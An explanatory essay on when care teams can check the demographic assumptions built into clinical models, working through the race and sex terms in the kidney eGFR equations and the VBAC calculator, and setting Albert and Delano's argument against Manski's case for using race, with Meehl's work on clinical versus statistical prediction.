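# When can a care team check a clinical model's assumptions about a patient?

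## How an assumption about a group enters one patient's care

A clinical model is a fixed rule, an equation or a trained system that turns data about a patient into an estimate, a score or a recommendation. Examples include a one-line kidney equation and a language model that suggests a treatment from a patient's notes. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, group simple flowcharts and artificial-intelligence systems together because clinicians use both to predict, diagnose and manage disease.

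A clinical model works from a few recorded facts about a patient and fills in the rest with what is typical of people who share them. A premise is anything the model assumes about the patient without measuring it. Many premises enter through demographic variables, which are recorded categories such as sex, race and age that the model uses as inputs. For example, men have more muscle than women on average, and a model that relies on this will be wrong about some men and some women. The care team, the clinicians who treat the patient, can examine, question and test that person, so they may be able to spot the mistake before it affects treatment. Whether they can depends a good deal on what kind of premise is wrong.

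### How a category changes the output

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) collected US clinical tools that had coefficients for race, which are numbers that raise or lower a patient's result according to the race entered. The American Heart Association's heart-failure score added three points for any patient not listed as Black, which raised the predicted risk of dying in hospital. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator put a low-risk white patient's risk of death from a coronary bypass at 0.492%, and at 0.586% when the user changed the race field to Black. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean subtracted 0.671 for African American women on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would lower a 60% chance of a successful vaginal birth to about 43%.

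These numbers come from other patients. Developers take a sample of people whose results they know and run a regression, which finds the coefficients that bring the model's outputs closest to those results. If members of a category still differ on average from everyone else after the regression accounts for the other inputs, the category gets a coefficient, even if nobody knows why they differ. According to Vyas and colleagues, the surgeons' society acknowledged that it did not know the mechanism behind the racial differences in its data, and the heart association gave no rationale.

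A large trained system may have no such number to look up. Horsfall and colleagues point out that insurance status or patterns of illness can carry information about race even into a model that has no race input. Each then serves as a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for something unmeasured.

### The kidney equations, worked through

The kidney equations are short and public, so anyone can follow a premise through them to the decision at the other end.

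The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood. In adults under 60, a normal value is above 90 millilitres per minute, and patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant (Poff, 2022, *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*). Measuring GFR directly is cumbersome, so laboratories usually report an estimate, the eGFR, calculated from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood.

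A patient's creatinine level may be high because the kidneys are failing or because the patient has a lot of muscle. The equation has no measurement of muscle, so it uses proxies. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a review of how doctors assess kidney function, lists age, sex, weight, height and race as proxies for muscle mass in adults.

A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published its creatinine equation in 2009, working from 10 studies with 8,254 participants. QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI*, an online calculator, has it in this form:

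$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min(S/\kappa,\,1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa,\,1)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

Here *S* is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is a reference level, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α also differs by sex, but it only matters when creatinine is below κ, because above κ the "min" term equals 1.

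Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, which is very high:

- His creatinine is 3.6 / 0.9 = 4 times the reference level.
- Raising 4 to the power −1.209 gives 0.1871.
- The age term is 0.993 to the power 50, or 0.7038.
- The product is 141 × 0.1871 × 0.7038 = 18.6.
- If the race field reads "Black", the last coefficient applies, and 18.6 becomes 21.5.

(With the age factor at four decimals, 0.9929, the results are 18.5 and 21.4. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

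The review *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces the 1.159 to a stepwise regression on the pooled studies, which selected creatinine, sex, race and age as predictors of GFR. Vyas and colleagues note that later analyses cast doubt on the usual explanation for this multiplier, that Black Americans have more muscle.

The gap between 18.6 and 21.5 matters because the threshold for starting a patient's waiting time lies between them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States. Under the kidney policy of OPTN (2024), an adult's waiting time starts when the GFR is 20 or lower, or when regular dialysis begins, whichever comes first. Poff explains that a transplant programme may register a patient at any GFR, but waiting time does not start until the patient meets one of these criteria. Waiting time weighs heavily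 in who gets the next kidney, so a late start generally means a later transplant.

So only one of the two men accrues waiting time for a transplant, even though their blood results are the same. Solving the 2009 equation for creatinine shows that a 50-year-old man without the race coefficient reaches an estimated GFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.4, while a man of the same age with the coefficient has to wait until his creatinine is about 3.8. Poff cites a study of one patient registry in which removing the coefficient would have moved 64 Black patients from above 20 to 20 or below.

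In 2021 the collaboration refitted the equation without race. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, sets it out as follows:

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min(S/\kappa,\,1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa,\,1)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

The same man's result is 142 × 0.1895 × 0.7327 = 19.7. For a 50-year-old woman with the same creatinine, the reference level is 0.7, so the ratio is 5.143 and the power term falls to 0.1401. Her result is 142 × 0.1401 × 0.7327 × 1.012 = 14.8.

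| Patient aged 50, creatinine 3.6 mg/dL | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Man, race field not "Black" | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Man, race field "Black" | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Woman, race field not "Black" | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Woman, race field "Black" | 16.2 | 14.8 |

At this creatinine level, sex changes the result more than race did. Most of the effect comes through κ, the reference creatinine level. Switching κ from 0.9 to 0.7 for a woman cuts the result by about 26%. The printed coefficient for women (1.018 in 2009, 1.012 in 2021) offsets only about a percentage point of that, so her result is about 25% below a man's in both equations. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the race correction was larger, but they compare only the printed coefficients, 1.159 for race and 1.018 for sex. A clinician who skimmed the formula for demographic coefficients would also miss the effect of κ. The reasoning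 behind the cut is that a woman probably has less muscle, so more of her creatinine must come from poor filtration.

OPTN has since barred race-based variables from the formulas that count towards waiting time, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving the same way. Without the variable, the equation still rests on an assumption about race, because it applies a single relation between creatinine and filtration to everyone. According to NIDDK figures, its estimates are on average about 4% too high for non-Black patients and 4% too low for Black patients.

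### Four kinds of premise, and what it takes to check them

A result like 19.7 is right for a patient only if several different things are true. Naming them separately helps because a care team checks them in different ways, and some are much easier to check than others.

The *record premise* is that the entry in the record is correct and means what the model takes it to mean. This premise can fail when a record system has only one "sex" field. Albert and Delano (2022) point out in *Sex Trouble* that the letter in that field could be the patient's sex assigned at birth, the sex on their billing documents or their gender identity. Consider a transgender man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.2. The 2021 equation gives 22.7 if his record has an M and 17.0 if it has an F, so the letter alone determines whether his waiting time starts. If he takes testosterone, it is unclear whether either number fits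 him. Race had the same problem. Poff notes that calculators offered only "Black" and "Not Black", so a patient with one Black parent could get either result depending on which option somebody picked.

To check an assumption based on a patient's record, a care team needs to know which field the model used and what the developers meant by it. Talking with the patient is then often enough, and it takes very little effort.

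The *average premise* is that the group's average difference holds for this patient. In the example most relevant to the kidney equations, Albert and Delano write that clinicians and researchers commonly take an "M" to mean higher muscle mass. That inference often fails, whether or not the patient is transgender. A woman who has lifted weights for twenty years may get an eGFR that is too low even though the F in her record is accurate.

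Unusual muscle is often visible, but neither talking to the patient nor looking at them will show whether the correct eGFR is 15 or 20. The team needs a confirmatory test, a second measurement that does not depend on the assumption being checked. For muscle, the usual choice is cystatin C, a blood protein that depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* supports using both markers where possible. The institute considers this particularly important when a patient is close to a critical value, as in a transplant evaluation. It leaves care teams to decide how to allow for small biases in each patient's estimate, and it acknowledges that clinicians do not routinely order cystatin C.

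The second measurement is only partly independent of assumptions about groups. The cystatin C equation has no race term, so it is a clean test of the old race coefficient, but it still multiplies the result by 0.932 for a woman. That is a 7% reduction, compared with 25% in the creatinine equation. The equation that combines both markers falls in between. At high levels of both, its result for a woman is about 16% lower than for a man with identical blood results. A team that doubts whether "F" is useful information about a particular patient would do better to look at the cystatin C result alone or measure the filtration rate directly.

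The *coverage premise* is that people like this patient were in the development data. *MDRD or CKD-EPI study equations for estimating prevalence of stage 3 CKD*, a critique of the 2009 equation, says that people over 70 were clearly under-represented in the data behind it. So for a 78-year-old, the age term extends a curve that the developers fitted mostly to younger people. The studies also enrolled people well enough to walk into a clinic, who are a poor match for someone in intensive care.

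Examining the patient will not show whether the equation's development sample included people like them. To check, the team needs a sufficiently detailed description of that sample. If the patient falls outside it, the team learns that the estimate deserves less trust, but not whether it is too high or too low. Measuring the filtration rate directly avoids this problem because the result does not depend on a development sample. A cystatin C estimate may not avoid it, because that equation has its own development sample, which could be missing the same people.

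The *target premise* is that the quantity the model predicts is the one that matters for this patient. The kidney example has a small, technical mismatch between the two. The equations give filtration per 1.73 square metres of body surface, a standard body size, whereas the threshold in the waiting-time rule is simply 20 millilitres per minute. For a large man with 2.2 square metres of body surface, an eGFR of 19.7 corresponds to an actual flow of about 25 millilitres per minute. The heart-failure score predicted death in hospital, but Vyas and colleagues report that clinicians were advised to use it in deciding whom to refer to cardiology. The patients most likely to die are not necessarily those a cardiologist can help most.

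To check the target, a team needs a plain statement of what the model predicts and in what units, and must compare that with the decision at hand. For body size, the team needs a height, a weight and a minute of arithmetic. In the heart-failure case, the team needs clinical judgement about which patients benefit from which care, and two competent teams might disagree.

### From a failed premise to a decision

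Finding a wrong assumption affects a patient's care only if someone acts on it. A clinician can override the model, which means departing from its recommendation. The transplant rules allow this because OPTN accepts a measured creatinine clearance as well as an estimated one. A team that doubted an estimate of 21.5 could collect the patient's urine over a day and measure how much creatinine the kidneys remove, without making assumptions about muscle. If the result was 18, the patient's waiting time could start.

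The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. A doctor may be showing this bias if they examine a very muscular woman, then copy the laboratory's eGFR of 14.8 into her transplant form without questioning it. A doctor who accepts a wrong number with no way of knowing it is wrong has made a different kind of mistake, and telling that doctor to be more vigilant will not help.

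A team that looks at one patient at a time can't detect some of a model's errors. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed results across a group of patients. If a model gives 100 people a 20% risk of some event and about 20 of them have it, the model is well calibrated for that group. It can still be wrong about every person in the group. Suppose 50 of the 100 are women with a true risk of 10% and the other 50 are men with a true risk of 30%. The expected total is still 20 events, but the model overestimates each woman's risk and underestimates each man's by ten percentage points.

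Splitting the results by sex would expose that error at once, but it takes many patients. It also takes many patients to detect that the 2021 kidney equation underestimates filtration rate by 4% for Black patients as a group. The estimate misses the measured rate by over 30% in more than one patient in ten, so a doctor who measured one Black patient's rate and found it 4% above the estimate would reasonably take that as a good result.

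## The argument that clinicians can look past categories and models cannot

A woman whose kidney function estimate is too low because she has a lot of muscle can tell her doctor that she lifts weights, and the doctor can order another test, but she can't give the equation that information. Albert and Delano turned this difference into a general argument about clinical models in *Sex Trouble*, a paper for researchers who train models on electronic health records. The argument is only a few sentences long, and it depends on what they say earlier about the records.

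### What a model learns from the "sex" field

The letter in the "sex" field can mean several things, and Albert and Delano add that the mix of meanings differs between hospitals and changes over time. Before records had a separate field for gender identity, many transgender people may have changed the sex entry hoping that doctors would treat them with respect, and local rules about changing a name could affect how many did so. So an "F" in one hospital's data from 2010 may not mean the same as an "F" in another's from 2020. A researcher with a large set of old records can't ask each clinician how they filled in the field. None of the machine-learning papers on health records that Albert and Delano found explained where the sex data came from or what they meant.

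They name three errors that researchers make with such data:

- *Sex confusion* is a failure to work out what the field means in a particular dataset.
- *Sex obsession* is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the variable that matters for most purposes. Women before and after menopause all have an "F" in their records, for example, but their oestrogen levels differ.
- *Sex/gender slippage* is the use of sex and gender as if they were interchangeable, when the data contain only one of them. A 2017 study by Walsh and colleagues used "gender" from hospital records to predict suicide attempts, although the hospital system only began to collect gender identity that year. Transgender people have a significantly higher risk of suicide, and a model built on the wrong variable could miss that.

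The main remedy they propose is *data richness*. A rich record shows not only whether a patient has a condition but also its time, severity and cause. For sex, this would mean recording current sex separately from sex assigned at birth, listing the organs a patient has (an organ inventory), and noting hormone status.

HIV prevention is their example of what happens without such detail. Several research groups have used health records to predict which patients doctors should offer pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that lowers the risk of infection. In a model by Marcus and colleagues (2019), male sex was one of the six most predictive inputs, and the model could not identify cases among patients recorded as female. Too few transgender patients had new diagnoses for Marcus's team to measure how well the model worked for them. A transgender woman might be recorded as "M" or "F" in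 these data, and a doctor would learn more about her risk from a short conversation about her sex life than from either letter. An earlier model by Krakower and colleagues did not use a binary sex variable, probably because its data came from a health centre that specialises in LGBTQ patients.

Their other main example is a model built by Lundberg and colleagues (2018) that warns anaesthetists during surgery when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall. Albert and Delano regard it as one of the better cases because anaesthetists can see which inputs lie behind a warning. But it takes sex from the health record without an analysis of what the entry means. They also worry about medical tests that apply a different offset or normal range depending on sex. If a model uses the results of such tests, a wrong entry could distort its output for whole groups of patients without any clinician noticing.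 Albert and Delano found no hidden offsets among the key inputs of the anaesthesia model, and they could only check because the model was interpretable. Creatinine-based eGFR is adjusted for sex in this way, so any model that uses it also takes in the assumption that women have less muscle, even if sex isn't on the model's own list of inputs.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Albert and Delano distinguish three levels of use. At the lowest, researchers study old data and the model plays no part in care. At the middle level, clinicians use the model in routine decisions and adjust its output as needed. At the highest, the model makes the final decision and no clinician intervenes. In 2022, Albert and Delano saw no sign that medical researchers wanted to use live machine-learning output in direct care, and they considered this fortunate.

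### The argument in steps

The passage about the care team follows the anaesthesia example. Albert and Delano write that a relationship with an individual patient can partly make up for thin data, since "a doctor may be able to look beyond whatever the demographics say". Algorithms developed by machine learning, they continue, "are the opposite of that". Spelled out, the argument has three claims and a conclusion:

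1. Models trained on health records make assumptions about patients on the basis of coarse categories, and some of these assumptions are false for some patients.
2. A care team can find out more about a patient than the category conveys, and can then set the category aside.
3. A trained model cannot do this, because it applies what it learned about the category to everyone in it.
4. Therefore, the less chance a care team has to check a model's assumptions before treatment, the greater the risk to patients who don't fit them.

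The kidney equations show that models make false assumptions about some patients. The contrast between teams and models is harder to defend. Albert and Delano say only that a doctor *may* be able to look further. The conclusion also requires that care teams do so reasonably often and that their corrections do more good than harm (when overrides improve decisions is partly a statistical question). The paper offers no evidence on either point, which is understandable because it is about data quality.

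Legal philosophy offers one way to support the contrast. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, discusses *individual justice*, the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalisation from earlier cases. Computer scientists use a similarly named measure, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Binns points out that a model can satisfy this measure and still fail to treat anyone as an individual. Everyone with the same recorded features gets the same output, however different they are in other ways. A person overseeing the model may be able to consider facts it leaves out, or mitigating circumstances it cannot weigh.

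Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. But he notes that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that it can create inequities of its own if only some people benefit from human judgement. A patient with a long appointment is more likely to have the model's assumptions checked than a patient in a crowded emergency department.

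Evidence from the courts suggests the worry about consistency is realistic. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms? (2026)* describes a study in which researchers trained a separate model on each magistrate's decisions in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. In some cases, judges treated similar defendants very differently. A judge who departs from the usual pattern may know something relevant that isn't in the court data or may be inconsistent, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

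A more basic objection to individual justice, which *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, is that a decision that seems to consider the individual is really a generalisation. In medicine this looks largely correct. A doctor who distrusts a creatinine result because the patient lifts weights is generalising about people who lift weights, and the cystatin C equation the doctor uses next generalises from its own study participants. But the argument in *Sex Trouble* only requires the doctor to have a relevant fact that the model lacked, and a doctor who generalises can still have one. Whether a woman has unusually high muscle mass is a question of fact, and a team can answer it correctly without deciding what would be just for her.

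### Clinicians sort patients too

In *The Power and Limits of Classification*, Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which the relevant facts were available but didn't help. A 32-year-old man, whom they call Sam, came to an emergency department after eight hours of severe, intermittent abdominal pain. His record listed him as male. He told the triage nurse that he was transgender, that a home pregnancy test had been positive that morning, and that he had "peed himself". He had stopped taking testosterone and blood-pressure medicine after losing his insurance, and his blood pressure was 185/84.

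The nurse classed Sam as a stable man with abdominal pain and untreated high blood pressure. Laboratory staff received a blood sample for a pregnancy test, but he waited several hours for a doctor. The emergency physician who then examined him found that he was late in pregnancy. He was in labour, and the umbilical cord had slipped down ahead of the baby, which called for an immediate caesarean. By the time he reached the operating room there was no fetal heartbeat, and the baby was stillborn.

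The nurse, not a computer model, sorted Sam into the wrong group. Stroumsa and colleagues think that a cisgender woman (a woman whose gender matches her sex assigned at birth) with the same symptoms would almost surely have been assessed more urgently, and that this might have revealed the cord problem in time. They attribute the delay to the nurse's implicit assumptions about who can be pregnant, even though her intentions were respectful and she ordered a pregnancy test. A crude written rule would have done better, such as sending anyone with a positive pregnancy test and severe pain for urgent obstetric assessment, whatever sex is recorded. This is a single case, published because it went badly, so we can't infer from it how often triage fails in this way, but it does show that hearing the right facts from a patient is not enough.

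After a caesarean, a patient can schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth, and many US clinicians have used the calculator described earlier, with its coefficients for race and ethnicity, to advise on the choice. In 2021, New York City's health department set up a coalition of health systems to remove race from clinical algorithms. The Digital Medicine Society's toolkit *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms* reports that the members that chose to work on the birth calculator found they made little use of it, but recognised that race often influenced their clinicians' advice about birth anyway.

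The toolkit gives no figures, and a survey at one member of the coalition suggests otherwise. Cron, Shapiro and colleagues sent questions to 356 clinicians at NewYork-Presbyterian and received 125 responses (*Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, 2024). Of those who responded, 65% used a validated calculator, and only 10% believed that race or ethnicity contributes to a successful vaginal birth. Respondents who didn't use a calculator ranked 11 factors that might inform their advice, and all put race and ethnicity in the bottom three, with 83% putting it last. Practice varied between members, since University Hospital at Downstate did not use the calculator in care, according to *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice*. Clinicians may also be unaware of how race affects their advice, or unwilling to report it. The New York finding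 is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it.

In *Automating Racism* (2024), Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues studied how clinicians used the calculator. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients across four US sites and recorded 14 prenatal visits. One clinician described a policy under which patients with a score below 63% had a caesarean. Another said that colleagues would probably enter a patient with any African ancestry as African-American. One patient, called Beatriz in the study, had a Hispanic mother and a white father, and could score 40% or 56% depending on the ethnicity entered. Her obstetrician suggested "white" because "Hispanic" would lower her score.

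Other clinicians set the category aside. Some entered every patient as white to cancel the coefficient, and some stopped using the calculator. One obstetrician supported a Black patient, Destiny, who wanted a vaginal birth despite a score of 12%, and defended the plan when a colleague questioned it. Destiny gave birth vaginally. The study is too small to establish how common either response was.

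Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, checked whether the calculator's 2021 revision changed care across the United States. Rates of attempted and successful vaginal birth stayed essentially the same overall and in each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Clinicians may have continued to apply the category themselves, or the score may never have influenced many decisions. National rates can't show which explanation is right, but they make it less likely that the race coefficient alone was holding down the number of attempts.

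Research on pain gives one account of where clinicians' own assumptions come from. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) tested whether false beliefs about biology go along with biased treatment. According to The Rheumatologist, 222 white medical students and residents in the medical part of the study read one case about a Black patient and one about a white patient, estimated each patient's pain and recommended treatment. They then answered questions about supposed biological differences, such as Black people having thicker skin.

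About half of the participants endorsed false beliefs of this kind. Those who did rated the Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations for that patient. According to the University of Virginia, accuracy was measured against the recommendations of ten experienced physicians, most of whom recommended a narcotic in both cases. Participants who rejected the false beliefs showed no such bias in treatment, but they did not ignore race entirely. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that they rated the Black patient's pain higher.

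*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Hoffman's 2016 work, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, as a failure. Their project repeated online experiments, and Hoffman's paper also included a study of laypeople, so the failure may not concern the medical trainees. The 2016 study is some evidence that false beliefs affect treatment, but the argument shouldn't rely on it heavily.

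Albert and Delano could accept all of this, since they claimed only that doctors may be able to look past demographics. Destiny's obstetrician did so, and eventually so did the physician who examined Sam. The nurse, however, had the facts about Sam but no procedure for turning them into an urgent assessment. A clinician may also share the model's assumption, and then can't serve as an independent check on it. For example, an obstetrician who already expects Black patients to have fewer successful vaginal births will take a low score as confirmation.

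### What a model can take in

The claim that a model cannot look past a category is true of a finished equation with a fixed list of inputs. Developers choose that list, though. In an earlier paper, Albert and Delano (2021), in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender*, show how much can depend on it. They studied a bathroom scale that estimates body fat by passing a weak current through the body. The water in fat-free tissue conducts electricity, so the resistance gives an indication of how much of that tissue there is. The manufacturer keeps its equation secret, but a published equation of the same type is:

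$$\text{FFM} = -4.104 + 0.518\,\frac{H^2}{R} + 0.231\,W + 0.130\,X + 4.229\ [\text{if male}]$$

FFM is fat-free mass in kilograms, *H* is height, *W* is weight, and *R* and *X* are two electrical measurements. Changing the sex entry from female to male adds 4.229 kilograms of fat-free mass, even if the body is the same. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, this lowers the body-fat reading by 6 percentage points. On the real scale, the reading fell by 10 points when Delano switched Albert's profile from a figure in a skirt to a figure in trousers.

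Albert, who is non-binary, had taken some steps in medical transition and put on muscle. "I could have told the scale more about me", Albert writes, but the scale had nowhere to enter it. Albert and Delano consider whether the manufacturer should drop sex from the equation, offer a neutral third option, or replace sex with the things it stands in for, such as hormone status and body shape. They favour replacing it but think this requires a lot of basic research first. In the meantime, they advise transgender, non-binary and intersex users to pick the category closest to their hormone balance.

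Stroumsa and colleagues' own recommendations undermine the claim that models cannot look past categories. They recommend recording sex at birth, gender identity and legal sex separately, and flagging patients who don't fit the usual classification. Software can do that flagging, and a triage model with an organ inventory and a field for pregnancy tests could have put Sam in the urgent group.

Nobody has to decide in advance which facts a language model can take into account. In 2026, a clinician can give such a model the full notes, or type in that the patient is a transgender man who has a uterus. If the notes recorded what Sam said at triage, the model would have the same facts as the nurse. It might also make the same mistake, since a model can read a fact without giving it the right weight. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compared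 language models with people on questions like Hoffman's. Testing can show how strongly such models react to demographic words.

A better argument for Albert and Delano's position is that clinicians have direct access to the patient. A model that reads notes depends on what somebody chose to write, and Albert and Delano warn that clinicians' notes often contain speculation about a patient's sex or gender. The physician who recognised Sam's pregnancy also felt his abdomen. A language model can suggest an examination or a cystatin C test, but someone still has to carry it out and act on the result. This practical advantage for the care team shrinks as models become able to question patients and order tests themselves.

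### Does leaving out a category harm patients?

The economist Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that "personalised" medicine is hardly ever specific to a person. Doctors classify patients by history, test results and demographic variables, and then use what happened to similar people. A doctor who looks beyond a patient's sex to their hormone levels is still using a category, but one with fewer people in it.

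Manski argues against the campaign to remove race from risk calculators, but the reasoning also applies to sex. Let *x* stand for the facts a calculator routinely uses, and *z* for one more, such as race. $P_x$ is the probability of disease among patients who share *x*, and $P_{xz}$ is the probability among those who share both *x* and *z*. Decisions based on $P_{xz}$ are on average at least as good for patients as decisions based on $P_x$, because a doctor who knows *z* can always ignore it. They are better if knowing *z* changes the best treatment for anyone. This holds whether the groups differ for biological or social reasons.

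In the earlier example, 50 women have a 10% risk of some event and 50 men have a 30% risk. Suppose a treatment always prevents the event, but its side effects are 15% as bad as the event. A doctor who knows only the average risk of 20% will treat all 100 patients, and the total harm is 100 × 0.15, equivalent to 15 events. A doctor who also uses sex will treat only the men. The total harm is then equivalent to 12.5 events: 7.5 from the men's side effects and 5 from events among the untreated women. The women are better off too, because on average the treatment would have done them more harm than good.

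Manski concludes that race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races, and asks its supporters why doctors should use every other predictive characteristic but not race.

The best reply is that the result assumes accurate probabilities. Suppose the figures of 10% and 30% come from faulty data, and the true risk is 20% for everyone. The doctor who considers sex still treats only the men, again at a loss of 7.5, but now 10 of the untreated women have the event. The total loss is 17.5, compared with 15 for the doctor who ignores sex. Manski states this assumption openly, but it has to be checked for each model.

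Clinicians may not have looked past race when using the birth calculator. In *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy where low scores lead clinicians to recommend fewer attempts at vaginal birth to Black and Hispanic patients. They cite a review of 302 patients who attempted one. About 44% of the Black and Hispanic patients who succeeded would have had an unfavourable score from a calculator that included race, compared with roughly 10% from one that didn't. These figures leave out the patients whose attempts failed, and any change that raises a group's scores will look good if only the successes are counted. Cron and colleagues cite a more relevant study from one urban medical centre, where the revised calculator predicted success more accurately and the old one had underestimated the chances of Black and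 Hispanic patients.

Race may still help predict the outcome. Hikade and colleagues report success rates of 67.0% for Black patients and 77.2% for white patients, without adjusting for the calculator's other inputs. If part of that gap remains after adjustment, Manski's question about why a calculator should ignore race still needs an answer.

The two sides mostly agree about better data. By Manski's reasoning, a team that knows a patient's training history or hormone level should do at least as well as one that doesn't, provided it knows what that fact implies about risk. Manski accepts that knowledge of DNA and environment might make race irrelevant. Albert and Delano acknowledge that dropping sex from the scale's equation would make its readings less accurate in aggregate. In *Sex Trouble*, they advise researchers not to assume either that sex matters or that it doesn't.

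They disagree about what to do when the better measurement is missing. If the category's numbers are accurate, Manski is right that using them gives better results on average. But the average includes people whom the category describes badly. In the example with accurate figures, a few of the 50 women might individually have a risk of 30%, and a doctor who goes by sex would leave them untreated. Leaving sex out of the model would protect these women but make the others worse off. Albert and Delano want the care team to have time to identify them, which would protect them without making the others worse off.

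### A narrower version of the argument

The argument holds if it doesn't depend on a fixed difference between people and machines. A wrong assumption about a patient is less likely to lead to the wrong treatment when someone can still change the decision by finding a relevant fact that the model didn't use. Care teams can often do this because they can examine the patient and order tests. They can't always do it, though, and they may need to do it less often if the model has better inputs.

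*Sex Trouble* describes a middle level of use, where clinicians adjust the output as needed. This version of the argument makes that level look too broad. It includes the obstetrician who supported a patient with a score of 12%. On paper it would also include the practice where a score below 63% meant a caesarean, because a clinician stood between the calculator and the patient there too.

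## When overriding a prediction helps: the statistical theory

Whether a care team should override a model's prediction is partly a statistical question. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the judgement of trained people with simple formulas. His best-known example favours human judgement. In the version Recht (2025) gives in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a statistical table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero.

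Overriding the table works in this example because the broken leg is certain, the table lacks it, and its effect is so large that nobody needs data on professors with broken legs. Sam's positive pregnancy test was the same kind of fact because it made the "male" in his record irrelevant to whether he could be pregnant. Most facts about patients are weaker. If Glotz only has a cold, his chance of going might fall from 90% to 70%, and the best guess is still that he will go. Someone who predicts that he will stay home whenever he has a cold will do worse than the table.

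### The record of formulas against clinicians

The earliest comparison Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. He compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the formula rated a man unlikely to violate parole, it was right about 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the time when they did the same. For ratings of likely to violate, the figures were about 51% for the formula and about 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction for everyone.

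Later studies mostly came out the same way. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In Recht's breakdown of the paper's 136 predictions, the formula did better by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in less than 6%.

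Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable given how researchers score predictions. In Meehl's comparison, both sides get the same facts, choose from only a few possible outcomes, and are judged by their average performance. If 80 of 100 patients with identical facts will recover, a formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 80 times. Suppose a clinician tries to pick out the 20 who won't recover but has no other information. On average, the clinician will be right about 64 of the 80 patients marked as recovering and 4 of the 20 marked as exceptions, or 68 in all. To beat the formula, the clinician has to be right about more than half of the patients marked as exceptions.

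A clinician who knows about the broken leg has an extra fact, so the argument doesn't apply to that case. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such facts, but he insisted on checking their exceptions like any other prediction, by counting how often they were right.

In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula see too many exceptions to it, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode the formula less often, but they knew of no adequate test of this.

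People override too often, probably in part because a striking fact feels decisive even when it only shifts the odds, as with the cold. Poor feedback is another likely reason. If a doctor admits a patient whose score supported discharge, and the patient does well, the doctor can't tell whether the admission was necessary. Reviews of this research also find that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. This suggests dividing the work so that the team finds out that a patient has unusual muscle mass and orders a cystatin C test, and an equation converts the result into a filtration rate.

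### Which group does the patient belong to?

A 50-year-old woman who has lifted weights for twenty years belongs to the groups of women, people aged 50 and people who lift weights, and the average relation between creatinine and filtration differs in each. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem: a person belongs to many groups with different averages, and the data don't determine which average is right for that person.

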